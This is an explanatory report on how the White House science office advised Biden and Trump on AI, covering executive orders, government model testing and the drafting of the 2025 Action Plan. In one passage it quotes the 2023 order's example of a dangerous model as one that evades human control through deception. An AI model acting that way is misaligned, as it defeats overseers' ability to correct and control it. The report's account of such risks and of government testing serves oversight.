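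The order used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to require safety information that the companies had previously offered voluntarily. Buchanan described this as building on their voluntary commitments. The companies therefore had some influence on the order before anyone drafted it, because it mainly required them to share the results of tests they had already agreed to run. When asked whether the companies were telling him everything, Buchanan said, "I'm sure no company is telling the government everything."

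Labor and civil rights organizations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, wanted the order to address harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination. When Biden met civil society advocates in San Francisco in June, he told them to take as long as they needed. Obama also helped draft the order, according to aides cited in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023).

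A few weeks before the signing, Prabhakar told an industry audience that the order would be broad and include everything Biden thought possible under existing law, according to FedScoop's *OSTP director teases upcoming AI executive order as measure to mitigate risks*. On Thursday, October 26, Biden gathered his aides in the Oval Office to settle the text. The meeting was scheduled for 30 minutes and lasted 70, in a week when he was also dealing with a mass shooting in Maine and the war between Israel and Hamas. He signed the order the following Monday. Given the time he spent on the draft, he probably considered it in some detail, so the text is better evidence of his views than most executive orders are of a president's views.

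### Who held the pen

Reed's office, which was part of the chief of staff's, probably controlled the drafting. Reed was a longtime political aide with no scientific training. Tech Policy Press' *Bruce Reed*, a contributor's biography, says he "oversaw national AI policy" as deputy chief of staff. Contributors often write their own biographies, but the order supports this one. It created a White House AI Council to coordinate the work and made the deputy chief of staff for policy its chair.

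Buchanan was the chief of staff's specialist. He had been a Georgetown professor who studied how cybersecurity and AI affect relations between states, and then handled technology on the National Security Council staff. He became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, after the company chiefs' visit and before their promises. The Cipher Brief also described him as an adviser to OSTP, so he may have worked across both offices. He called Elizabeth Kelly, another White House aide, "a key partner in the executive order". She later headed the government's AI Safety Institute.

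At the CSIS event in December 2024, the host suggested to Buchanan that the order and the Blueprint read as if they came from a different administration than the national security memorandum on AI that Biden had issued that autumn. Buchanan answered that the same people had written Biden's AI policy. He can't have meant this literally about the Blueprint, because he credited Nelson's team for it a moment later. His claim is more plausible for the order and the memorandum, and it suggests that a small, stable group around him and Reed wrote both, though he did not say who wrote which parts.

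A year earlier, National Security Council staff had taken a technical argument about AI to the president. In October 2022 the administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. According to Buchanan, he and a few colleagues, including Tarun Chhabra and Chris McGuire, had become convinced that computing power was central to the future of AI and that the United States and its allies controlled the supply. He praised Biden and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, for being willing to "hear this argument from a bunch of tech folks". Buchanan is describing his own success, and he added that China's use of the chips to modernize its military was reason enough for the controls. Still, the episode shows that a judgment about where AI was heading could reach Biden through the security staff, before ChatGPT was released and with no evident need for OSTP.

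The security staff's role in the 2023 order is less clear. Buchanan said that the order contained some national security material, "but not a ton". The military and intelligence questions went into a separate memorandum, which the order assigned to the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy.

### What the order gave OSTP to do

The Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024) counts more than 100 specific actions in eight areas, including workers' rights and international leadership. The section on safety and security, which has the most to do with how powerful AI might become, contains 27 tasks. The Commerce Department and its agencies led or shared nine of them, while OSTP led one and shared another. The table gives the main tasks, with the deadlines listed by the Congressional Research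 Service.

| Task | Lead | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Require companies to report on the training and testing of their most powerful models | Commerce | January 28, 2024 |
| Define which models and computing centers the reports must cover | Commerce | January 28, 2024 |
| Write guidelines for developing and testing AI safely | NIST, part of Commerce | July 26, 2024 |
| Plan and build tools for evaluating AI models | Energy | July 26, 2024 |
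| Report to the president on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Homeland Security, with support from Energy and OSTP | April 27, 2024 |
| Report to the president on powerful models that anyone can download | National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of Commerce | July 26, 2024 |
| Create a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA | OSTP | April 27, 2024 |
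| Write technical specifications for that screening | NIST and OSTP | April 27, 2024 |
| Draft a national security memorandum on AI | National security adviser and deputy chief of staff for policy | July 26, 2024 |

OSTP's own task was to create a framework to reduce the danger that AI could help someone design a biological weapon. Anyone with such a design would still need the genetic material, which specialist companies make to order. The framework would encourage those companies to screen customers' requests, and agencies that fund life science research would require their researchers to buy only from companies that followed it. The plan was sensible and required knowledge of biology, but it addressed one risk at the point where a design becomes a physical object. Commerce and Energy were responsible for measuring what AI models could do.

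The company reports were the nearest thing in the order to OSTP's 2016 plan for tracking progress towards general AI. The government could now demand information, rather than ask for it, about any model trained with more than a set amount of computing, initially 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. Researchers estimated that no existing model had needed that much, and that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had used slightly less. In a speech two weeks after the signing, published in Cuéllar and Prabhakar's *The Future of AI Governance* (2023), Prabhakar said the purpose was for the government to know when a company was training a new model at the frontier.

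A threshold of this kind measures the computing used to train a model, which is a rough guide to what the model can do. Prabhakar said in her speech that better engineering and more efficient methods were reducing the computing needed for any given level of ability, which is the main reason to doubt that the threshold would remain a good guide. One company, MosaicML, had spent $450,000 on a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had cost more than $4 million to train. If that trend continued, dangerous abilities would eventually appear in models below the threshold. The threshold was still a reasonable choice for 2023, because the most capable models also used the most computing, and officials can count operations before there is a model to test.

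The definitions section of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) describes the models of concern as large models, trained on broad data and usable in many settings, that are very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of its three examples is a model that evades human control through deception. The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence. The order did look slightly ahead by requiring the Department of Energy's evaluation tools to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could do, but none of the 27 tasks involved estimating when AI might match people at most kinds of work.

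OSTP had one of 28 seats on the council that Reed chaired. Buchanan said the agencies met every deadline. Kornbluh coordinated the work until January 2025, when Trump returned to office and revoked the order.

### Whether the science adviser set the course

TIME's profile suggests that the order might not have happened if Prabhakar had not shown Biden ChatGPT. This is hard to believe as it stands. The profile was part of a list of influential people in AI, and it relied on her recollection of the meeting. By the spring of 2023, tens of millions of people were using ChatGPT, the company chiefs were about to visit the White House, and PCAST was discussing AI with the president. Biden would have heard about the technology anyway. A demonstration in the Oval Office could have made him take it seriously a few weeks earlier and given him confidence that he understood it.

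In *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Arati Prabhakar* (Hendrix, 2024), Prabhakar credited Biden and Harris with making AI a priority and issuing the order. Presidential advisers nearly always give the president credit, so her account is weak evidence about her own role in it.

The view that political staff ran the process is better supported. Zients and Reed explained Biden's thinking to the press when the order came out. They had an interest in looking important, but the order itself put Reed in charge of coordination, gave most of the technical work to Commerce, and gave OSTP a narrow role. The pattern continued in September 2024, when Zients, Sullivan and the director of the National Economic Council called in the heads of AI and energy companies to discuss electricity for data centers. Buchanan, who recounted that meeting, said the government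 moves much faster when the chief of staff's office cares about something.

Technical explanation is still an important service. Prabhakar told the Associated Press in August 2023 that AI models were "black box in nature", meaning that nobody can fully explain how they reach their answers. She compared them to medicines, since doctors cannot predict exactly how a drug will act on each cell of a patient's body, but clinical trials can show whether it is safe and effective enough to use. On that view, the government should first develop good tests, and it need not wait until somebody can explain the models. The order took the same approach by directing NIST to write guidelines for evaluating AI and the Department of Energy to build evaluation tools.

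If Biden accepted that comparison, his science adviser influenced a central part of the order. But she was not the only source of the idea of testing. The companies had promised in July to test their models, and NIST had published a framework for managing AI risks in January, so the preference for testing can't be traced to OSTP the way the labeling rules can be traced to the fakes Biden saw. Most likely, Reed, Zients and Buchanan decided what the order would contain and who would carry it out, while Prabhakar helped the president understand what he was signing and strengthened the case for testing. Biden's curiosity made their work easier.

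Prabhakar mostly explained the AI that existed and the harm it could do soon. In her September 2023 testimony she sorted the risks into four groups: fraud and false information, safety and security, privacy and civil rights, and jobs and the economy. None of the four was about systems more capable than people. A year later she told the Washington AI Network, in *Arati Prabhakar, Director, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2024), why she had little interest in measuring AI models against human intelligence. If she advised Biden the same way, he learned a good deal from her about what AI could do to fraud victims, workers and patients, and very little about whether AGI was possible or when it might arrive.

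## Kratsios's OSTP and its link to government AI testing

Michael Kratsios, who succeeded Prabhakar in 2025, studied politics and has worked in investment, in government and at an AI company. He is not a scientist, but he may have had better access than Prabhakar did to the government's own evidence about AI, because in 2026 officials from the Commerce Department center that tests new models began reporting to the White House.

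### An adviser without a science degree

According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's science adviser pick pivots agenda's focus away from climate* (2025), Kratsios's only degree is a bachelor's in political science. He worked as a venture capitalist for Peter Thiel, the technology investor and Trump donor, before joining the first Trump administration in 2017 to work on AI, drones, cybersecurity and quantum computing. In 2019 Trump chose him as the nation's chief technology officer, a post inside OSTP. In July 2020 he also became acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering, and in that role he supervised DARPA, the agency Prabhakar had once run. Between Trump's two terms he was a managing director of Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models.

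At his confirmation hearing in February 2025, Kratsios promised to "build a deep bench of policy experts" who would give the president and the White House the technical advice they needed, according to GovCIO Media's *Kratsios Brings AI, 5G, Future Tech to OSTP Forefront*. He also told senators that AI policy should let American AI companies grow and make American AI the world's default.

Trump's written instructions to Kratsios were mostly about the research system. He asked for "new paradigms for the research enterprise", including new ways of funding and sharing research. In an open letter of March 26, 2025, he also asked how the United States could stay ahead of its adversaries in technologies such as AI. A good answer would need some forecast of where AI is heading, but Trump did not ask for one.

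Some scientists thought the appointment was a mistake. Michael Lubell, a physics professor and former spokesman for the American Physical Society, called it "an utter disaster" and predicted the end of climate science in the government. Neal Lane, Bill Clinton's science adviser, replied that technology now mattered much more to the White House than it used to, and that Kratsios had experience that "could be more important than a Ph.D." Kelvin Droegemeier, the meteorologist who ran OSTP while Kratsios was chief technology officer, praised his vision and his grasp of geopolitics. Lane's support counts for more than a former colleague's, because Lane had served a Democrat and had earlier criticized Kratsios's appointment to the Trump administration.

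Lubell was worried about neglect of climate and medicine, and Lane was talking about running the office, but AGI raises a different difficulty. An adviser without research training can ask sensible questions about it, but he has to rely on others to judge whether a new result is important or a company's forecast is plausible. A science degree would not remove the problem, since OSTP consulted plenty of scientists in 2016 and still judged general AI to be decades away. This reliance on others makes the choice of staff more important.

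### The AI staff

Lynne Parker had the strongest technical background of the AI advisers who joined Kratsios at the start. She has a doctorate in computer science from MIT, researched robotics at the University of Tennessee, and was the first director of the National AI Initiative Office, which OSTP opened in January 2021. Trump chose her in December 2024 to run PCAST's staff and advise the OSTP director, and in 2025 she was OSTP's principal deputy director.

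Trump named Sriram Krishnan senior policy adviser on AI in the same announcement. Krishnan trained as an engineer in India, managed products at Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter, and became a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He worked closely with David Sacks, then the AI czar, so he belonged as much to Sacks's circle as to Kratsios's. Dean Ball, who had studied history and had written about AI policy at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, arrived in April 2025, helped write the AI Action Plan, and left that August.

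Only Parker had been an AI researcher. Krishnan knew the industry and Ball knew the policy arguments, so they were roughly the group of policy experts Kratsios had promised. In Prabhakar's office, too, a policy expert, Karen Kornbluh, had coordinated the work on Biden's order.

OSTP's budget was too small for it to build its own team to test AI models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the government to have more technical capacity, put the full yearly cost of one AI expert at about $350,000. At that price, OSTP's entire budget of just under $8 million would pay for 22 experts, with almost nothing left for other staff. Kratsios therefore has to rely on evidence from outside his office when he advises the president on what AI models can do.

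### AI as a tool for science

Since the Action Plan, most of OSTP's public work on AI has treated the technology as a way to speed up research. The largest project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump started by executive order on November 24, 2025, and compared in urgency to the Manhattan Project. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), requires the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform. Scientists are to use the platform to train models for particular fields and to build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) that will test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The department also had to review which federal laboratories could let AI direct experiments run by robots.

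The energy secretary runs the platform, while Kratsios, as assistant to the president for science and technology, provides "general leadership" and coordinates other agencies' involvement through the National Science and Technology Council. The secretary had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific problems for the mission, in fields such as fusion and biotechnology. Kratsios then had 30 days to review the list and work with other agencies to extend it. The Energy Department was to try to have a first version of the platform working on at least one of the problems by late August 2026.

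On July 22, 2026, Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission from more than 15 agencies. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the project as "led by the White House". MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, called it an Energy Department initiative, which describes its daily operations more accurately because the department has the computers and laboratories.

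The order also requires the energy secretary to send the president a yearly report on the mission through Kratsios and the OMB director. The first was due by November 24, 2026. The report must cover, among other things, "measurable scientific advances" made with the platform. A frank account of these advances would help a president judge how much of a researcher's work AI can already do, which bears on how soon AGI might arrive. But most of the required contents concern the program itself, including its computers, users and commercial partners, and the officials who write the report are also responsible for the mission's success.

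A day before the Genesis announcement, Kratsios released *Science: A New Golden Age*, a report on how the government should pay for research. The White House's *Science* page presents it as the successor to Vannevar Bush's *Science: The Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report that established the federal role in supporting basic research. The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* describes an attempt to reshape about $200 billion in yearly research spending. The report cites as a model a National Institutes of Health award that gives selected scientists up to $700,000 a year for five years without requiring a detailed experimental plan. According to the American Institute of Physics, Kratsios and Vought published a budget memorandum alongside the report and gave the science agencies 90 days to write plans for adopting the new practices.

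All this closely follows Trump's request for new ways to fund research. The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* (2026) concluded that the two documents could disrupt which scientists, groups and projects receive federal money. Kratsios was promising a golden age while total federal research funding was shrinking. On the day of the Genesis announcement, he told a House committee that this funding would fall in 2027, Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

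Kratsios defended the program in an interview published in The New York Times in October. Donovan (2026), in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, summarizes its main claims: science is slowing down, companies should play a bigger part in it, and researchers and their institutions must adapt to a revolution in AI to stay relevant. Donovan considers the evidence for a slowdown relatively weak. The claim about AI implies high expectations of the technology, but someone can expect AI to transform laboratories without having a view on AGI.

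Under Kratsios, OSTP has also issued six numbered memoranda to agencies. One concerns "adversarial distillation", in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of an American one. Another sets a national policy for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, a task that Biden's order also gave to OSTP in 2023.

The Action Plan also referred to a forthcoming national plan for AI research and development, which OSTP was to lead. The plan is not among the ten items dated from May 22 to October 29, 2026, in the office's White House news list, so OSTP either finished it before then or has yet to finish it. Only one of the ten, the Genesis announcement, has AI in its title. The others include technology agreements with Sweden and Finland, a speech about nuclear power and an award ceremony. Press releases are a poor guide to private advice, but OSTP was talking in public mainly about other subjects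 during months when new AI models were alarming much of the government.

### The June 2026 executive order

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, both much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks by themselves. According to the Institute for Progress, the White House responded by hurriedly setting up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids, hospitals and other essential services, still had no access to Mythos.

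Trump planned to sign an executive order in response on May 21 and had invited leading AI executives to the ceremony. He rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks, who had by then left as AI czar, raised concerns. This account comes from the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a revised version on June 2. BGR calls it scaled back, while Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two drafts nearly identical. The clearest known change during drafting is that companies would give the government early access to a model for 30 days instead of 90, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

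Kratsios's advice is not known. If the account of Sacks's part is right, a former official whom the president listens to stopped a text that had already been through the White House's clearance process, and a formal right to comment on drafts does not protect an adviser against that.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a voluntary testing scheme. A company developing a powerful model can ask the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The government then uses classified tests to assess the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, sets the threshold. If the model is above it, the company can let the government use the model for up to 30 days before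 releasing it to other trusted partners. The company and the government choose together which partners get early access. The order expressly rules out using the scheme to create a licensing requirement.

Kratsios has only a consultative role in the scheme. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had to consult him, the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department when they designed the tests and the framework. The NSA director must also consult him about the threshold, but the decision stays with the NSA, an intelligence agency. These consultations give the science adviser a formal reason to see evidence about the strongest models, which Biden's order never gave Prabhakar.

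The 2026 order uses a better measure than Biden's 2023 order because it relies on what a model can do rather than the computing used to train it. But it covers only cyberattacks. A model that did the work of a whole research laboratory but was mediocre at hacking could fall below the threshold, although it would be much stronger evidence that AGI was near than a model that excelled at hacking. Because the tests are classified, outside scientists cannot check their quality.

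The administration finished the voluntary framework by August 3 and arranged to discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official who confirmed this gave no details of the framework.

### The center that tests AI models

The order does not name the Commerce Department office that the Institute for Progress calls the government's main hub for tracking advanced AI. The department founded it as the AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a stronger focus on national security and foreign AI. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and its use here does not mean that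 the center has started looking for machines far beyond human ability.

The center is very small for its job. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, and a loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brought the total to about $15 million. Before Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out, the administration asked for $27 million for 2027. The Institute for Progress estimated that the center would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Action Plan, or $26 million for a limited version. The institute was arguing for more money, but its comparison with Britain is hard to dismiss. The British government's equivalent has about eight times the center's yearly allocation, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report.

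Much of the cost comes from finding out what a model can really do. Testers have to experiment, because a model may fail a task on its own but succeed with better tools or a different approach. They also have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or merely tried every possibility, and whether a badly written question caused a failure. The institute estimated that running tests and following AI progress continuously would cost $13.7 million a year, more than the center's entire appropriation.

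That part of the work is the closest the government comes to the tracking that OSTP proposed in 2016. The institute argues that sound policy requires clarity about what future models will be able to do and what it will take to build them. A team that could explain both to the president could give him most of what he needs to judge whether AGI is feasible. In the institute's view, "this function largely doesn't exist". Experts brief policymakers too seldom, and their briefings tend to be general and sanitized.

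The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. Officials confirmed on July 20 that his replacement, Chris Fall, had resigned after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST, the center's parent agency, has since served as acting director while still running the rest of the institute.

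By August the center had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. Members of Congress asked why. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center, so the reason remains unknown. The center may have too few staff, or its findings may now be classified or politically awkward.

### Moving closer to the White House

While the center was losing its directors, the White House was taking a larger role in running it. In about April 2026, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to manage the center jointly with the Commerce Department, according to a senior Commerce official quoted by The Information. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the official's account on October 12. It is unclear whether Kratsios and Cairncross accepted immediately.

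The same report said that three senior officials from the center, whose names are not public, were to move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring the center's leadership closer to where the White House makes its decisions on AI. Each official's account favors his own side a little. In one, Commerce offers to share control, and in the other, the White House fixes a problem that Commerce had caused. The two accounts are compatible, and together they suggest that the move was under discussion for months.

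The newest evidence is an Associated Press report from November 8, in which two former government officials described the White House arrangement as informal and recent. They said the center's officials had been asked to report to "an office of the White House" but did not specify which one. The center therefore still belongs to Commerce, and the head of NIST is still its acting director, but some of its senior officials also report to a White House office.

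Suppose the center finds that a new model can run a long scientific project without help. Ordinarily, the finding goes to the head of NIST and then to the commerce secretary, who decides whether to raise it with the White House. Under the new arrangement, a senior tester can tell Kratsios directly, and Kratsios, as an assistant to the president, can tell Trump. That leaves two fewer officials who could stop the finding, and less chance that technical detail is lost on the way.

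Kratsios's advice can influence Trump only if Trump listens, and there is no public record of what Kratsios tells him privately about AI. His public appearances suggest how far his responsibilities extend. He represented OSTP at a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI in September 2026, and he has testified to Congress about the administration's AI work at least three times since the Action Plan came out. But he was not among the four officials Trump named in October to lead the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). A tester's finding may reach Kratsios quickly and then have to compete with advice from the task force's leaders.

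### Independence and influence

Critics fear that the new arrangement will make the center's findings political, and that White House officials could change or suppress an inconvenient result about cyberattacks or biological weapons, perhaps to please the AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press (AP) that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts would be able to shape policy on such powerful technology. The AP's report compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, publish the results and set national standards.

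The opposing argument is that an independent finding does no good if nobody with power hears it. Closeness to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The Institute for Progress's description of rare and sanitized briefings supports the argument, as does the confusion after the release of Mythos, when the government was unprepared despite more than a year of warnings from experts.

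The earlier disputes over the supersonic airliner and missile defense bear on both arguments. Johnson overruled scientists who had advised him in person, so access alone guarantees little. Under Nixon, officials misrepresented the scientists' advice, and outsiders could see this only after the advice was published, usually because Congress or the scientists themselves forced its release.

The halt in publishing therefore seems more worrying than the change in reporting lines. Senior testers could brief the White House privately and still publish most of what they find, leaving out details that would help an attacker. If they only give private briefings, outsiders cannot tell whether Kratsios passed on a result accurately or whether the president ignored it. The halt came before the reported move in October, so the move cannot have caused it. It is harder to say whether White House officials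 had already influenced the center by then, because Lutnick had made his offer in April.

Closer contact also does not give OSTP an overall assessment of AI progress if nobody has made one. The center tests for particular dangers, and the classified tests under the June order concern cyberattacks. Kratsios could receive every result promptly and still be unable to tell Trump whether AGI was two years away or twenty, unless someone had the job of combining the results and assessing what they implied about future models. Prabhakar also lacked such a person, and had less direct access to the results.

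### The two directors compared

| | Arati Prabhakar (2022 to 2025) | Michael Kratsios (since 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Applied physicist | Bachelor's degree in political science |
| Earlier career | Head of NIST and DARPA; Silicon Valley executive and investor | Investor with Peter Thiel; chief technology officer in Trump's first term; Scale AI |
| Rank | OSTP director, assistant to the president, Cabinet member | OSTP director and assistant to the president |
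| Known meetings with the president on AI | Showed Biden ChatGPT in spring 2023; had discussed AI with him "several times" by August that year | Content of private meetings is not public |
| AI staff | Karen Kornbluh led work on the 2023 order; Alondra Nelson's team wrote the Blueprint before Prabhakar settled in | Lynne Parker, a computer scientist; Sriram Krishnan, an engineer and investor; Dean Ball, a policy writer, until August 2025 |
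| Main AI documents | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (mostly Nelson's work); DNA and RNA screening under the 2023 order | AI Action Plan; memoranda on distillation and on DNA and RNA screening; general leadership of the Genesis Mission |
| Access to test results | Indirect: companies reported to Commerce, and OSTP had one seat of 28 on the White House AI Council | Closer: other agencies must consult him on classified cyber tests, and three senior testing officials were to report to him and the National Cyber Director |

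## How the 2025 AI Action Plan was drafted

OSTP led the writing of the AI Action Plan, which Trump released on July 23, 2025. The plan replaced Biden's 2023 order, which was probably drafted by political staff rather than OSTP. OSTP began work on the plan by asking the public for ideas, and received more than 10,000 replies. In its reply, the AI company Anthropic forecast that AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners could arrive as soon as late 2026. The plan includes several policies that Anthropic wanted, but not the forecast.

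### The order of January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office and signed a new one three days later, on January 23. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) gave three officials 180 days to write an action plan and submit it to the president: the assistant to the president for science and technology (Kratsios), the special adviser for AI and crypto (David Sacks), and the national security adviser. They had to coordinate with the president's economic and domestic policy advisers, the OMB director, and any agency heads whom Kratsios and the national security adviser considered relevant.

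The order assigned the work to Kratsios as a presidential assistant, so he could start before the Senate confirmed him as OSTP director. It also set the plan's aim, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It did not require anyone to forecast how capable AI would become, or by when.

A week after the plan's release, Kratsios said at a think tank event that the people preparing the order during the presidential transition had argued over whether to write another national AI strategy (CSIS transcript, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025). They decided they wanted actions that agencies could begin as soon as possible. That choice favored proposals an official could carry out with existing powers, and left little room for questions about where the technology was heading.

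### Ten thousand replies

OSTP published its request for comments on February 6, together with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NITRD, the program that coordinates federal research on computing. The comment period closed on March 15. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported on March 21 that OSTP had received 8,755 comments, but the government published 10,068 on April 24. The lower figure was probably an early count.

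Those who replied included Paul McCartney, New York governor Kathy Hochul and OpenAI head Sam Altman (Tech Brew, 2025). Kratsios said he had wondered who would notice a request from an office that few people had heard of.

For *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard team (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) read 45 submissions closely and had one of Google's AI models sort all 10,068. The model discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. After some corrections by hand, 16 of the remaining submissions came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society". That last label is misleading because it covers private individuals, universities, trade associations and companies outside the technology industry, such as PepsiCo.

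The model also gave most replies two labels from a list of six outlooks, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". When the team repeated the task with an OpenAI model, the two models agreed on the type of sender about 99 percent of the time and on outlook about 85 percent. Agreement between the models does not prove that either was right. Some of the team's rules were also crude. One classed a comment that stressed American leadership in a global race as the view of a "national security hawk".

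The close reading supports the broad findings, so they are still believable. Companies mostly wanted fast development, light regulation and American leadership, while the rights groups and academics wanted accountability and protection from harm. Another 463 replies contained few detailed recommendations but strong objections to the way AI was developing, often because companies had trained their models on copyrighted work without permission.

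Carvão and colleagues did not ask the model to record forecasts, so their data cannot show how many people told the government when they expected AGI. A reply predicting AGI by 2027 could receive the same labels as one predicting it a century from now.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests and proposed rules about AI. Some of the comments came from NITRD's site, so they may include replies about the Action Plan. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organizations cited more research and more law. This weakens the common fear that companies win these consultations by overwhelming officials with technical material. It also means that an official who wanted evidence about AI's future, rather than a company's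 opinion of it, would often have done better to read other groups' submissions.

### What the submissions said about timing

Anthropic (2025) sent its submission on March 6. It defined "powerful AI" as a system that can match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines; use a computer in every way a remote worker can; work by itself on complex tasks for hours, days or weeks; and control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. The company expected that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".

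This was a fairly good forecast by the standards a president should apply. It had a date and a definition that people could later check. But Anthropic gave no probability and did not say what result would change its mind. It explained the date only by "current research trajectories" and a reference to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. An early date also served the company's interests, because it strengthened the case for building 50 gigawatts of new power capacity for AI by 2027 and for using AI throughout the government. Its other requests were less obviously self-serving, including that the government require companies like Anthropic to test their systems if evidence emerged of critical risks to national security.

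Anthropic stated the forecast inconsistently. The submission's introduction says flatly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which would mean by January 2029. A summary on its website expected it in "late 2026 or early 2027", without the words "could" and "as soon as". An aide summarizing the forecast in one line for the president could have chosen any of these versions, which differ by more than two years.

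The earliest of those dates has now arrived. In mid-2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if the long-standing relationship between computing power and AI's abilities held for "only a year or two longer", which points to 2027 or 2028. Despite this modest delay, Anthropic's forecast still looks much better than the one OSTP published in 2016.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants safeguards on AI, made a narrower prediction to OSTP that within a few years the most advanced models would probably be able to design devastating cyberattacks or produce deadly pathogens (ARI, 2025). The prediction about cyberattacks had largely come true by the spring of 2026, with Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5.

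Most of the other prominent requests did not depend on when AGI might arrive. OpenAI wanted federal law to override state AI laws, which it described as a patchwork that could slow innovation. Google wanted the same for state laws affecting the most advanced models, and argued that rules should depend on how people use AI, since a mistake by an autocorrect program matters less than one in an emergency room. According to Andrews, a reporter for a privacy professionals' association, both companies asked for the right to train models on copyrighted works, which people in Hollywood and a newspaper chain opposed.

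Universities wrote mainly about education, research and democracy. Carnegie Mellon wanted schools and colleges to teach AI within many subjects instead of as a separate field, IAPP reported. A research group at Harvard warned that AI could create a false appearance of public agreement and manipulate voters. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted legally enforceable checks for bias. Unlike most large companies, Anthropic made safety a central concern, so OSTP received the combination of a forecast of very powerful AI and a demand for government testing mostly from Anthropic.

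### Who wrote the plan

Dean Ball, the policy writer on Kratsios's staff, has given two long interviews about the drafting. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said that OSTP received the lead role on the second or third day of the administration. The office therefore "held the pen", which meant deciding what to do when agencies' comments conflicted. Ball said he did this himself for the "vast majority" of the process.

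He can only have meant the writing, because he joined in mid-April, according to MeriTalk, when almost half of the 180 days had passed and the comment period had been over for a month. His interviews don't make clear what his colleagues had written before he arrived. He told Statecraft that by late April the draft was about 75 percent like the published plan. In *Navigating AI Policy* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), a podcast recorded on his last day in government, he gave a slightly later date, the end of April or early May. On either date, he finished a first draft covering dozens of subjects within about three weeks of arriving.

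Ball could write so quickly because he had done most of the research before he joined. He came to believe that the White House was a poor place to develop new ideas, because staff sometimes had only 20 minutes or an hour to settle a complicated question. He learned a good deal about electricity for data centers from a few of the public comments. Groups representing dairy farmers made him want a section on agriculture, but he dropped it because he lacked proposals he felt sure about. Ball called the public's contribution essential in *America's AI Action Plan*, his note on the plan's release. But the technical judgments in the draft seem to have come mostly from what he already believed as a well-read outsider, rather than from any inquiry by OSTP's scientists for the plan.

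Agency review took about two and a half months. Ball sent each agency only the paragraphs and recommendations that concerned it, whereas an executive order is usually circulated in full. He described this as 20 to 40 separate reviews running in parallel. It reduced the risk of leaks and kept officials from rewriting parts of the plan outside their field. He also had an AI model play the part of the agencies to prepare for their objections. Agencies saw the complete plan only at the last minute, and he asked them to approve only their own parts.

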